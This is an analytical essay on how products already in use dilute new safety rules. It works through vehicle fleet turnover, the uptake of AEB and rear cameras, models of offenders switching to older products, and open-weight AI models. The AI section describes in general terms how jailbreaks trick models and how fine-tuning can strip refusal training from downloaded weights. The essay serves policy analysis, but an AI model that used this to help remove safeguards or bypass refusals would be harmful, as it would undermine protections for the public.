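# How products already in use limit the value of new safeguards: vehicles, connected devices, firearms and AI models

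## Why safeguards on new products leave old products untouched

Safety rules for manufactured goods usually apply only to new products, not to those people already own. The American rule on rear-view cameras is a typical example. Drivers reversing cars and light trucks were killing about 210 people a year in the United States, and almost a third of the victims were children under five. In response, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014). It requires new vehicles under 10,000 pounds to show the driver a zone ten feet by twenty directly behind the vehicle, which in practice means a camera and a screen. Manufacturers had until 1 May 2018 to comply fully.

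On 2 May 2018, most cars on American roads still had no backup camera. The Highway Loss Data Institute estimated in *Predicted availability and prevalence of safety features on registered vehicles* (2020) that 40 percent of registered vehicles had one in 2019, including cars whose makers had fitted cameras voluntarily, some as early as the 2002 model year. The rule didn't apply to cars people already owned, and NHTSA wrote in a footnote that the full yearly benefit would probably not arrive until 2054.

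Similar delays follow new safeguards on home routers, guns and, more recently, AI models. The length varies by product, and for AI models that anyone can download, the delay may never end.

### The basic terms

A safeguard is a feature or control meant to prevent harm from accident or misuse, such as the camera or a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The installed base, or stock, is all the units of a product in use at a given time. Turnover is the replacement of old units by new ones, usually given as a share of the stock per year. Cars turn over slowly. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) put the American stock at 289 million light vehicles, of which owners scrap about 4.5 percent a year.

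Coverage, the share of products in use (or of their total use) that has a given safeguard, is easy to overstate. In 2019, half of registered American vehicles were models that offered a rear camera, either as standard or as an option. Because some buyers had not paid for the option, the Highway Loss Data Institute put actual coverage ten percentage points lower.

A safeguard's coverage can also change when measured by use instead of units. People drive new cars more than old ones, so cameras on new cars cover a larger share of miles than of cars. NHTSA estimated that vehicles of the 2018 model year would deliver about two thirds of their lifetime benefit by 2028. But if people who intend harm seek out units without the safeguard, it covers a smaller share of harmful use than of units, possibly much smaller.

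Grandfathering means exempting units made before a rule took effect. The rear camera requirement applies to vehicles built on or after 1 May 2018 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *NHTSA Announces Final Rule Requiring Rear Visibility Technology*, 2014), so the owner of a 2009 pickup never had to add one. Lawmakers have decent reasons for such exemptions. Refitting old units often costs more than building the feature in, enforcement would mean finding every owner, and the owners bought something legal.

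A substitute is another product that serves the same purpose well enough for the user in question. A ten-year-old laptop is a good substitute for a new one for someone who writes letters, but not for someone who edits films. Likewise, whether an old product undercuts a safeguard on a new one depends on who wants the old product and what they want it for.

### What decides how far the old stock matters

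The first factor is how long a product lasts. If people replaced a product every two years, a rule on new units would cover nearly all units in use within a few years. When units last for decades, the rule may take decades to have its full effect.

A product's long life is less of a problem if someone can fix units after they are sold. A carmaker can recall a model, though the owner has to bring the car in. A software company can send a fix overnight to every machine that still accepts updates. A maker that can do neither has to wait for owners to replace their old units.

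A safeguard's value also depends on whether people who mean harm can choose older products without it. Backover crashes are accidents, and drivers don't pick cars for their blind spots, so if 40 percent of cars have cameras, the cameras prevent very roughly 40 percent of the crashes they would prevent if every car had one. But a burglar, hacker or poisoner can seek out a product without the safeguard, so having it on 90 percent of the products in use may do little to stop them if the other 10 percent are easy to find and good enough for the job.

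Three kinds of product show these features in different mixtures:

- Vehicles last for decades and their makers can reach them only through slow and incomplete recalls, but hardly anyone picks an old car in order to do harm.
- Connected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, often stay plugged in for years after the maker has stopped sending updates, and attackers can scan the internet for exactly those units.
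- Firearms can work for generations, no manufacturer can alter one after sale, and a buyer who wants a feature that a new law forbids can look for an older gun that has it.

### What an AI model is, and who holds the copy

The AI model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer trains the model by using software to adjust the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs become useful. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the finished model for far less.

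A developer's control over an AI model depends largely on who has the model's weights. With a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor that traffic and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, copy and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements between full secrecy and full openness, including hosted models that customers may partly retrain. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights do not release their training data and code.

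Open weights let a hospital run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and let researchers adapt a model to a language that its developer ignored. The NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, listed such privacy and customization among the consequences of publishing weights. It also listed the developer's loss of the ability to control or see what users do.

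### Which safeguards survive a download

Some safeguards for AI models change the model's weights, and others are separate programs or people on the developer's side of the connection.

| Safeguard | How it works | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so that the model does not learn it | It stays in effect, though a skilled user can try to teach the model the missing material |
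| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | It travels inside the weights, but further training can remove it |
| Filters | Separate software screens requests and answers | They work only if the new user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of misuse and closes accounts | It is gone, because the user no longer needs an account |

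Refusal training is the safeguard that most users encounter. After the main round of training, people rate the model's answers, and software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If the raters mark down answers that help with a crime, the model learns to decline. Developers then collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway, and train the model to refuse those too.

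Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, which means giving it a short extra round of training on a fairly small set of examples they choose. The NTIA noted that customizing a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and that someone who removes the safeguards can then share the altered copy. Anyone who wants a model without safeguards can use that copy instead of repeating the work.

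Safeguards can also weaken without bad intent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for people who publish modified models. The checklist includes warnings that safety properties do not automatically carry over to modified copies and that a little additional training can degrade them. A firm that tunes a model for legal drafting might weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

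Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because a user cannot restore knowledge that the model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples before training can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as adding defenses afterwards. However, the removed material may also be useful to a vaccine researcher, and filtering appears to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

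Hosted models are still vulnerable. In one public exercise, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But when the developer of a hosted model learns of a new jailbreak, it can change the model or the filters on its own servers, and every user gets the change. The developer can also retire an old model this way and so replace the entire stock in an afternoon.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two such models, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

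An unsafeguarded model, meaning one in circulation whose safeguards are absent or easy to remove, combines the problems of all the older products. Its file does not wear out. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but a motivated person can get the file from someone who kept it. A would-be criminal blocked by a hosted model's safeguards can use a downloaded model instead.

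How well a downloaded model substitutes for a hosted one may depend on the task. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by less than a year. A gap of that size may not matter to someone writing scam emails, but it may matter a lot to someone attempting something at the limit of what any model can do.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a product poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a stated baseline, such as a world that already contains similar products.

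Regulators have long subtracted what would have happened anyway when estimating benefits as well as risks. NHTSA calculated that rear cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one. It credited its own rule with only 13 to 15 of them, because it expected carmakers to put cameras on 73 percent of new vehicles by 2018 even without the rule. The larger figure estimates the effect of the cameras themselves. Deciding whether the rule is worth its cost requires the smaller figure, which is only as reliable as NHTSA's prediction about carmakers.

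AI developers now reason about risk in a similar way. Before releasing its open-weight models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, and compared it with open models that anyone could already download. On most of the tests, at least one existing model scored nearly as well without such tuning. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. This conclusion about marginal risk depended on the other models already being available.

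For AI, this raises the question of whether a developer or regulator should require less of a new model because existing models already make the same harm possible.

If a person refused by the new model can get the same help from an old one within the hour, the refusal prevents little, while the restriction still burdens honest users. The NTIA found the marginal approach useful for a similar reason, as it wanted to avoid holding open-weight models to stricter limits than alternatives with a similar balance of risk and benefit.

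Yet the agency added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. Part of the difficulty is that each new release becomes one of the systems against which people will judge the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of increases in risk, each acceptable when measured alone, can add up to a large total increase.

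## Calculating what a new safeguard achieves while old stock remains

Accidents and deliberate harm require different calculations, so this section uses a simple model for each to estimate how much old products reduce the effect of a new safeguard. The inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration, except where they come from a source.

### Harm that strikes by chance

Suppose owners replace 7 percent of a product's stock every year, picking the units at random, and every replacement carries a new safeguard. After one year, 93 percent of the units are old. During the second year owners replace 7 percent of those, which leaves 93 percent of 93 percent, or about 86 percent. The old share keeps shrinking by the same factor, so with yearly turnover r, coverage after t years is

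coverage = 1 − (1 − r)^t

At 7 percent turnover, coverage is about 30 percent after 5 years, 52 percent after 10 and 77 percent after 20.

If harm would otherwise be spread evenly across the units in use, a safeguard reduces total harm by coverage times effectiveness, where effectiveness is the share of harm it prevents in a unit that has it. A safeguard that halves harm in those units therefore cuts the total by about 26 percent in year 10. Over the first decade the cut is closer to 16 percent, because most units lacked the safeguard for most of that time.

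A new safeguard's effect depends heavily on how long the product lasts. If a constant share r of units is replaced each year, the average unit lasts 1/r years, so a 7 percent replacement rate corresponds to a life of about 14 years.

| Yearly turnover | Average life | Coverage after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Year-10 cut in harm, if the safeguard halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
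| 25% | 4 years | 76% | 94% | over 99% | 47% |
| 7% | 14 years | 30% | 52% | 77% | 26% |
| 2% | 50 years | 10% | 18% | 33% | 9% |

Coverage rises more slowly as fewer old units remain. At 7 percent annual turnover, it passes 50 percent in under 10 years but takes about 32 to reach 90 percent. *From innovation to penetration* (2017), which models the Norwegian vehicle fleet, shows the same pattern. A change in new vehicles takes 5 to 25 years, sometimes longer, to appear to a similar extent in the whole fleet, and the lag is longer for higher target levels of penetration.

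For the same reason, starting late reduces coverage for years. If a rule takes effect six years late, coverage in what would have been year 10 is 25 percent instead of 52. In *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy*, Keith, Houston and Naumov (2019) studied one such delay, a proposal to freeze American fuel-economy standards from 2020 to 2026. They found that the freeze would raise the fleet's fuel use beyond 2040, because the less efficient cars sold during the freeze would stay on the road.

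### Growth and use

A growing stock makes coverage look better than it is, because some new products add to the stock instead of replacing old ones. Gargett, Cregan and Cosgrove, who model the Australian car fleet, write that new sales equal the vehicles scrapped plus the growth of the fleet. In the United States, S&P Global Mobility counted just over 16 million new registrations in 2024, while owners scrapped about 13 million vehicles, or 4.5 percent of the fleet, so the fleet grew by about 3 million.

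If those rates held and every new vehicle carried a safeguard, about 43 percent of vehicles would have it after ten years. With the same scrappage rate but no growth, the figure would be 37 percent. The six-point difference comes entirely from additional vehicles, and in both cases some 180 million of today's vehicles would still be on the road. With growth, the fleet would be about 11 percent larger. A safeguard that halves the harm per vehicle would therefore leave total harm 22 percent lower than without it, but only 13 percent lower than today, assuming that the risk per vehicle otherwise stays the same.

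Weighting by use pushes the other way for cars, since people drive new ones more. If a new unit gets u times as much use as an old one, then

coverage of use = u × coverage / (u × coverage + 1 − coverage)

If units with the safeguard are used 1.5 times as much as those without it (u = 1.5), the 52 percent of units that have it in year 10 account for 62 percent of use. A safeguard that halves the harm from each use then cuts total harm that year by 31 percent instead of 26 percent.

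### How real turnover differs

Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, used American registration records from 1999 to 2009 and found that owners scrapped about 1.6 percent of two-year-old vehicles in a year, but 14.4 percent of 19-year-old ones. The constant-turnover formula wrongly assumes that owners scrap nearly new cars with the safeguard at the same rate as old cars. Nearly all the early replacements actually remove a car without the safeguard.

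NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2016) shows the difference. It assesses a proposal to put radios in new cars so that they could exchange safety messages with nearby vehicles. NHTSA expected new vehicles to make up just under 7 percent of the fleet in the first year, about the turnover in the example. Its forecast, which uses survival rates by age, has radios in 56 percent of vehicles in year 10 and 91 percent in year 20, even though only half of new vehicles would need one in the first year and three quarters in the second. The simple formula gives 52 and 77 percent, so it is a decent guide to the first decade but much too low for the second. NHTSA's forecast passes 95 percent in year 24, whereas the formula takes 41 years to reach that level.

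Forecasters also have to guess how turnover will change. In its 2020 forecast, the Highway Loss Data Institute assumed that new registrations would grow by 1.2 percent a year. It averaged the loss of vehicles at each age over 30 years, then reduced that loss slightly for each later model year because cars have been lasting longer. In a scenario that repeated the slump of 2007 to 2009, with new registrations falling by 42 percent in a single year, a feature would reach 95 percent of vehicles only a year or two later than in the main forecast.

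A safeguard can slow its own spread if it makes new products more expensive, because buyers then bid up the price of used ones and owners repair cars they would have scrapped. Jacobsen and van Benthem estimated that when used cars rise 1 percent in value, owners scrap about 0.7 percent fewer of them. In their model of fuel-economy standards, 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings are lost through the used market. In the 7 percent example, a safeguard costly enough to raise used prices by a tenth would lower turnover to about 6.5 percent and year-10 coverage only from 52 to 49 percent. A cheap camera would have a much smaller effect.

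### Safeguards that depend on two parties

Many crashes involve two cars, but the share of crashes prevented still equals coverage times effectiveness under a simple assumption. NHTSA shows this in a side calculation about fully automated cars, which assumes that such a car prevents only the crashes its own driver would have caused. If a share p of cars are automated, both cars in a crash are automated with probability p², and exactly one is with probability 2p(1 − p). The automated car would have been at fault in half of these mixed crashes. Adding p² to half of 2p(1 − p) gives p, which is the coverage.

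The radios are different because they work only when both cars have one. If cars meet at random, the chance that both have the safeguard is coverage squared. At 7 percent turnover, that is about 9 percent in year 5, 27 percent in year 10 and 59 percent in year 20. A safeguard that halves harm when both parties have it would cut total harm by 13 percent in year 10, about half of what a one-party safeguard achieves.

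NHTSA's own formulas are slightly less strict, because not every function needs the same equipment in both cars. Its proposal required only the radio and left the warning software to carmakers, who would add it gradually. A left-turn warning works if the turning car has the software and the oncoming car has at least a radio. For 2034, the 14th year, NHTSA forecast software in 56 percent of vehicles and radios in 74 percent. Multiplying the two gives 41 percent for the left-turn warning. A warning about cars crossing at an intersection needs radios in both cars but software in at least one, which raises the figure to 51 percent.

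These calculations assume that the cars in each encounter are drawn independently from the national fleet. NHTSA left out regional differences because it did not expect them to affect the national rate, which seems slightly too lax. Suppose half of all encounters happen in places with 72 percent coverage and half in places with 32 percent. Average coverage is still 52 percent, but both cars have the safeguard in 31 percent of encounters, rather than the 27 percent expected with uniform coverage, because equipped cars mostly meet each other. But if the people who drive the oldest cars crash more per mile, even a one-party safeguard will prevent less than its coverage suggests.

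### Harm by people who choose their tool

Independence fails completely when people seek out units without the safeguard. The use formula gives a first estimate of the effect. Suppose 90 percent of units have the safeguard, but people who mean harm use any given old unit ten times as often as any given new one, so that u is 0.1. Coverage of harmful use is then 47 percent. If they use old units a hundred times as often, coverage is 8 percent.

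At that point it makes more sense to count people than products. Suppose 100 people would each do one unit of harm with a new product that had no safeguard. The safeguard stops 90 of them. Of those, 27 give up and 63 turn to the old product, which is less useful, so each does only 0.8 units of harm. Those 63 do 50.4 units of harm in total, and the ten whom the safeguard failed to stop do another 10. Total harm is 60.4 units instead of 100, so the safeguard averts 39.6.

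In general, let e be the safeguard's effectiveness and s the share of blocked users who switch. H_new is the harm that everyone together would do with the new product, and H_old the harm they would do with the old one. Then

harm averted = e × [(1 − s) × H_new + s × (H_new − H_old)]

The safeguard averts all the harm that people who give up would have done, but for people who switch, it averts only the difference in harm between the products. The expression simplifies to e × (H_new − s × H_old). In the example, e is 0.9, s is 0.7, H_new is 100 and H_old is 80.

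The same safeguard would avert 90 if there were no old stock. Once the old product is as good as the new one, the safeguard averts 27, all from people who give up.

| Change to the example | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| The safeguard becomes perfect (e = 1) | 44 |
| The old product is half as useful (H_old = 40) | 64.8 |
| Half as many people switch (s = 0.35) | 64.8 |
| Everyone who is blocked switches (s = 1) | 18 |
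| The old product is as good as the new one (H_old = 100) | 27 |
| It is as good, and everyone who is blocked switches | 0 |

Perfecting the safeguard gains 4.4 units, while halving either the old product's usefulness or the number of switchers gains about 25.

This formula does not include coverage. When harm happens by chance, each old unit adds some risk, so the number of old units matters. But someone who chooses an old unit needs only one, so the risk depends on how good it is and how easily he can get it. Coverage can still matter indirectly if old units become so rare that finding one takes real effort. That may eventually happen with a physical product, such as a magazine made before a ban, but not with a file that anyone can copy.

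The formula also covers only harm that people would have done with the new product if it had no safeguard. The safeguard doesn't affect someone who would have used the old product anyway.

### How readily people switch

In the best-studied case of switching, attackers moved to a different method of attack rather than an older version of the same product, but the same reasoning applies. After American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of attack. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other logistically complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for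 one. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that hostage-taking rose where facilities had weak protection.

A research review on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, supports the same conclusion with less certainty. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6.8 more non-hijacking attacks per unit of time, and the effect on all attacks together was not statistically significant. The total may still have fallen, because the data may have been too noisy to show it. Attack counts also leave out how severe each attack was. One-for-one substitution means s is close to 1, but the safeguard still helps if the substitute does less damage. A safeguard can also backfire, as in Sandler's other example, where fortifying American embassies reduced attacks on the buildings but led to more assassinations of officials outside them. If everyone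 switches to a more harmful substitute, the formula gives a negative number.

Enders explained that when one kind of attack takes more money, time or risk, rational attackers switch to a similar one. So s is not really fixed. People switch if what they expect to get from the old product outweighs the money, time and risk it takes to obtain and use it.

Suppose that switching costs are spread evenly across people, from zero to some maximum, and that the gain from switching is proportional to the old product's usefulness. Set the maximum so that 70 percent switch when H_old is 80, as before. If the old product's usefulness drops to 40, only 35 percent switch, and the safeguard averts 77.4 rather than the 64.8 in the table. If it rises to 100, 87.5 percent switch, and the safeguard averts 11 rather than 27. The old product's quality matters in two ways, because a better substitute attracts more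 people and lets each of them do more harm. Raising switching costs helps even if the old product remains equally useful. Doubling the maximum cost halves the share who switch at H_old of 80 and raises the harm averted from 39.6 to 64.8.

For AI models, the old product's relative usefulness may be high on some tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best hosted model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Test scores don't translate directly into harm, because building a working weapon takes much more than a good answer, so this small gap doesn't mean that H_old was nearly equal to H_new. Both hosted and open-weight models have also improved since then. Unlike a 2009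 pickup, which never gets better, the best freely available model improves whenever someone publishes a stronger one.

A single s and a single H_old also leave out large differences between people. An intelligence agency and a teenager have different alternatives, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives each group its own chance of already having a substitute.

### When defenders respond

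Neither formula accounts for what potential victims do to protect themselves. Suppose that while offenders look for the old product, defenders fix half of the weaknesses that both products exploit. H_new falls to 50 and H_old to 40. Under the formula, the safeguard now averts 19.8 units of harm instead of 39.6, so it looks half as valuable, even though total harm has fallen from 60.4 to 30.2. If defenders could make those fixes only because the safeguard gave them time, the formula leaves out the safeguard's most useful effect.

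*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) accounts for the defender's response by modelling an attacker and a defender over a series of rounds. The developer's release policy decides which generation of AI model each side can use in each round. The defender gains by having the better model for a while and patching vulnerabilities before the attacker catches up. To keep the game solvable, the paper assumes that the defender can see the attacker's progress and time patches accordingly. Real defenders can't, so the game overstates their strength, whereas the simpler formulas leave defenders out altogether.

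## Vehicles: how long safety features take to reach the fleet

Safety features have typically taken almost four decades to spread from the first luxury models that offered them to 95 percent of registered American vehicles. The best evidence comes from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body funded by car insurers, which has published forecasts for more than a decade.

### How HLDI makes its forecasts

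HLDI records whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable on each series of each make in each model year, then matches this list to registration counts going back to 1976. It is harder to work out how many buyers paid for an optional feature. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) is based partly on vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers, which show the features on individual cars. For other vehicles, researchers used regressions to estimate this from model year, size, class and price, or in the worst case from model year and price alone.

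Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. In 2023 it was standard on 20.6 percent of registered vehicles and optional on another 15.7 percent. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) estimated that 28 percent of registered vehicles had it, which implies that a little under half of the buyers offered AEB as an option chose it.

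HLDI projects forward from its assumptions about sales and scrappage by fitting a curve that depends only on calendar year and model year. The curve flattens as it nears 100 percent, so it is of little use for predicting when the last few vehicles will have a feature. HLDI also acknowledged in 2015 that some features may never reach every vehicle because people keep old cars as collectables. It therefore uses 95 percent as the endpoint.

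The forecasts have tended to move later. Electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in the 1995 model year. An early HLDI forecast, reported by the trade magazine Work Truck, was that ESC would reach 95 percent of vehicles 34 years later, in 2029. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2015) gave 2032, the 2022 edition gave 2035 and the 2024 edition 2034. One likely reason is that HLDI now expects fewer new cars. In 2015 it assumed that new registrations would grow by 2 percent a year, but by 2024 it assumed 0.7 percent. A forecast for the 2040s could easily be wrong by five years.

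### Three features from launch to 95 percent

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) went on sale in the 2006 model year. By the 2015 model year it was standard or optional on 39 percent of new vehicle series, yet models offering it made up only about 4 percent of registered vehicles. New features usually start on expensive cars that sell in small numbers, so counting models overstates how common the features are on the road.

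Coverage then rose quickly. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022) estimated that 18 percent of vehicles had AEB in 2021 and forecast 43 percent for 2026. The 2024 edition forecast 51 percent for 2028, and the May 2025 edition, whose figures the National Safety Council has published, forecast 55 percent by 2029. Together, these figures amount to a gain of four or five percentage points a year. Both the 2022 and 2024 editions forecast that AEB would reach 95 percent in 2045.

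| Feature | First model year | Required on new vehicles from | Share of registered vehicles | 95 percent expected in | Years from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | September 2011 | 80% in 2023 | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | May 2018 | 49% in 2021, 78% forecast for 2029 | 2040 | 38 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | September 2029, under the current rule | 28% in 2023, 55% forecast for 2029 | 2045 | 39 |

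The ESC figures slightly overstate how many vehicles have it. HLDI had no data on how often buyers chose the option, so it counted every vehicle whose model offered it.

More than half of each delay comes after nearly every new vehicle has the feature. ESC should reach 95 percent 23 years after the rule that required it, and rear cameras 22 years after theirs. AEB was standard on 78 percent of new series by the 2023 model year, 22 years before it should reach 95 percent. HLDI uses the same scrappage assumptions for all three projections, so they don't independently confirm the pattern. But ESC's actual spread so far looks similar. Three years after the rule took effect, 47 percent of registered vehicles were models with ESC available, and after twelve years 80 percent were.

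### What a mandate changes

In its 2015 edition, HLDI asked what would happen if regulators required various features on all 2016 models. Some would have reached 95 percent coverage as much as six years sooner. Front crash prevention, a broader category that includes systems that only warn the driver, would have reached that level in 2039 instead of 2045.

The gain is small because carmakers would have fitted many of the features anyway. Suppose that without a mandate, the share of new cars with a feature would rise evenly from 46 percent in the first year to 100 percent in the tenth, and that owners replace 7 percent of the fleet each year. A mandate in the first year would put the feature on all new cars nine years early. By the coverage formula in the previous section, 52 percent of the fleet would then have it in year 10, compared with 40 percent without the mandate. But the fleet would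 reach 95 percent coverage only about three years sooner. That three-year difference understates a mandate's benefit, because most of the benefit comes from the extra equipped cars in the first decade or two.

In 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's parent organization, brokered a voluntary commitment by twenty manufacturers to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles rated up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000. Stellantis, the last manufacturer to do so, has now met the second deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

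On coverage alone, the carmakers' promise makes a fairly good case for voluntary action, but it set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 in both. The federal rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Many current systems far exceed the old threshold, but HLDI's 28 percent figure counts a weak 2015 system the same as a good 2023 one. Only 21 percent of vehicles in 2023 had AEB that could detect pedestrians.

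### The status of the emergency-braking rule

NHTSA issued a federal rule on automatic emergency braking in light vehicles in 2024. Under NHTSA's November amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), most vehicles must comply by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers have another year.

On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The change is not final, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests it is. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

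NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on cars that brake when nothing is in the way. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, that called the delay unnecessary. The group found the decision especially odd because the Transportation Department is also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking.

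The long life of cars supports arguments both for and against the delay. At about 16 million new registrations a year, a two-year delay lets manufacturers sell some 32 million more vehicles that need not meet the standard, and many of those will still be on the road in the 2040s. If the spread of ESC and rear cameras is a guide, systems that meet the standard would reach 95 percent of the fleet around 2052 under the current deadline and 2054 under the proposed one, or somewhat sooner if manufacturers comply early. However, a system that brakes hard for a shadow on the highway would stay in use just as long unless the maker fixed it. The harm from waiting depends mostly on how much worse the cars sold in those two years turn out to be, and NHTSA's tests of 2025 models are not enough to determine that.

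### From registered vehicles to crashes prevented

A new safety feature covers a larger share of miles driven than of registered vehicles, because newer cars are driven more. According to mileage schedules NHTSA published in 2006, a typical car is driven about 14,000 miles in its first year and only a little over half as many in its twentieth. People with long commutes tend to buy newer cars, and a household with two cars often takes the newer one on long trips. If vehicles with AEB are driven 1.4 times as many miles on average as those without, which is plausible while nearly all the equipped vehicles are under ten years old, then AEB on 28 percent of vehicles covers about 35 percent of miles. The gap between the two shares shrinks as the equipped vehicles age.

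The share of miles driven by cars with the latest features overstates how many of the deadliest crashes involve such a car, because older cars protect their occupants less well. NHTSA reported in 2013 that, in fatal crashes, the driver of a vehicle at least 18 years old was 71 percent more likely to die than the driver of one no more than three years old. Part of that gap may come from differences between the drivers.

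Estimates of AEB's effectiveness depend on the outcome measured. In a study published in 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars that had forward collision warning and AEB with those of the same models without them. The systems cut the rate at which cars struck the vehicle in front by about half. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported an HLDI finding that AEB alone reduced the rate of property damage claims by 13 percent. Those claims include many mishaps that AEB was never meant to prevent, such as scraped doors in parking lots.

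Multiplying each effect by coverage gives a rough estimate for the whole fleet, before any adjustment for miles.

| Year | Vehicles with AEB | Cut in front-to-rear crashes, if AEB halves them | Cut in property damage claims, if AEB prevents 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| 2029 | 55% | 28% | 7% |
| 2045 | 95% | 48% | 12% |

Both effects are for cars already on sale, and newer systems should do better. The 13 percent comes from HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), which compared six bundles of features and four features sold separately. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), which describes the results, noted that benefits grew as Mazda combined systems and updated them. But Mazda is only one manufacturer, and its buyers may not drive like everyone else.

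A broader 2023 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety modeled both the spread and the effectiveness of driver assistance features. According to the National Safety Council's summary, the study's central projection is that these features will prevent about 249,000 deaths in the United States from 2021 through 2050, an average of about 8,300 a year, with a range of 152,000 to 298,000 for the whole period. Even with those lives saved, the projected number of road deaths stays roughly level over the three decades.

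### Costlier new cars keep old ones running

All these forecasts depend on how long people keep their cars, and Americans are keeping them longer. The average light vehicle was 10.4 years old in 2008 and 12.8 in 2025. It reached 13 years at the start of 2026, according to the Korean business daily 헤럴드경제 미주판's *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* reports a slightly lower figure, 12.9 years, from the Auto Care Association, a trade group. S&P Global Mobility put the average age of passenger cars at 14.5 years in 2025, against 11.9 for light trucks, because buyers of new vehicles have moved to trucks and SUVs.

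Better-built cars explain part of the trend, and high prices explain some of the rest. The average new vehicle sold for a record of more than $51,000 in the autumn of 2026, according to Kelley Blue Book data reported in *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S* (Rubin, 2026). By early December the average was above $52,000, according to *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026).

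A safety or pollution rule can raise the price of new cars, which increases demand for used ones and keeps old cars on the road longer, as the previous section described. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in a 1982 paper on emissions standards. If old cars pollute far more than new ones, a rule that makes every new car cleaner can temporarily increase total pollution.

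A rule that makes new cars cleaner but more expensive can raise total emissions at first if owners keep their old cars longer. Suppose 100 old cars each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and owners replace seven of them annually with new cars that emit 2 units. After one year the fleet emits 944 units. Now suppose a rule cuts emissions from new cars to 1 unit but raises their price. If owners still replace seven cars, the total falls to 937, but if they replace only six, it is 946, slightly more than without the rule. The rule increases first-year emissions if replacements drop by more than about 11 percent. Later, the old cars wear out anyway and cleaner ones replace them.

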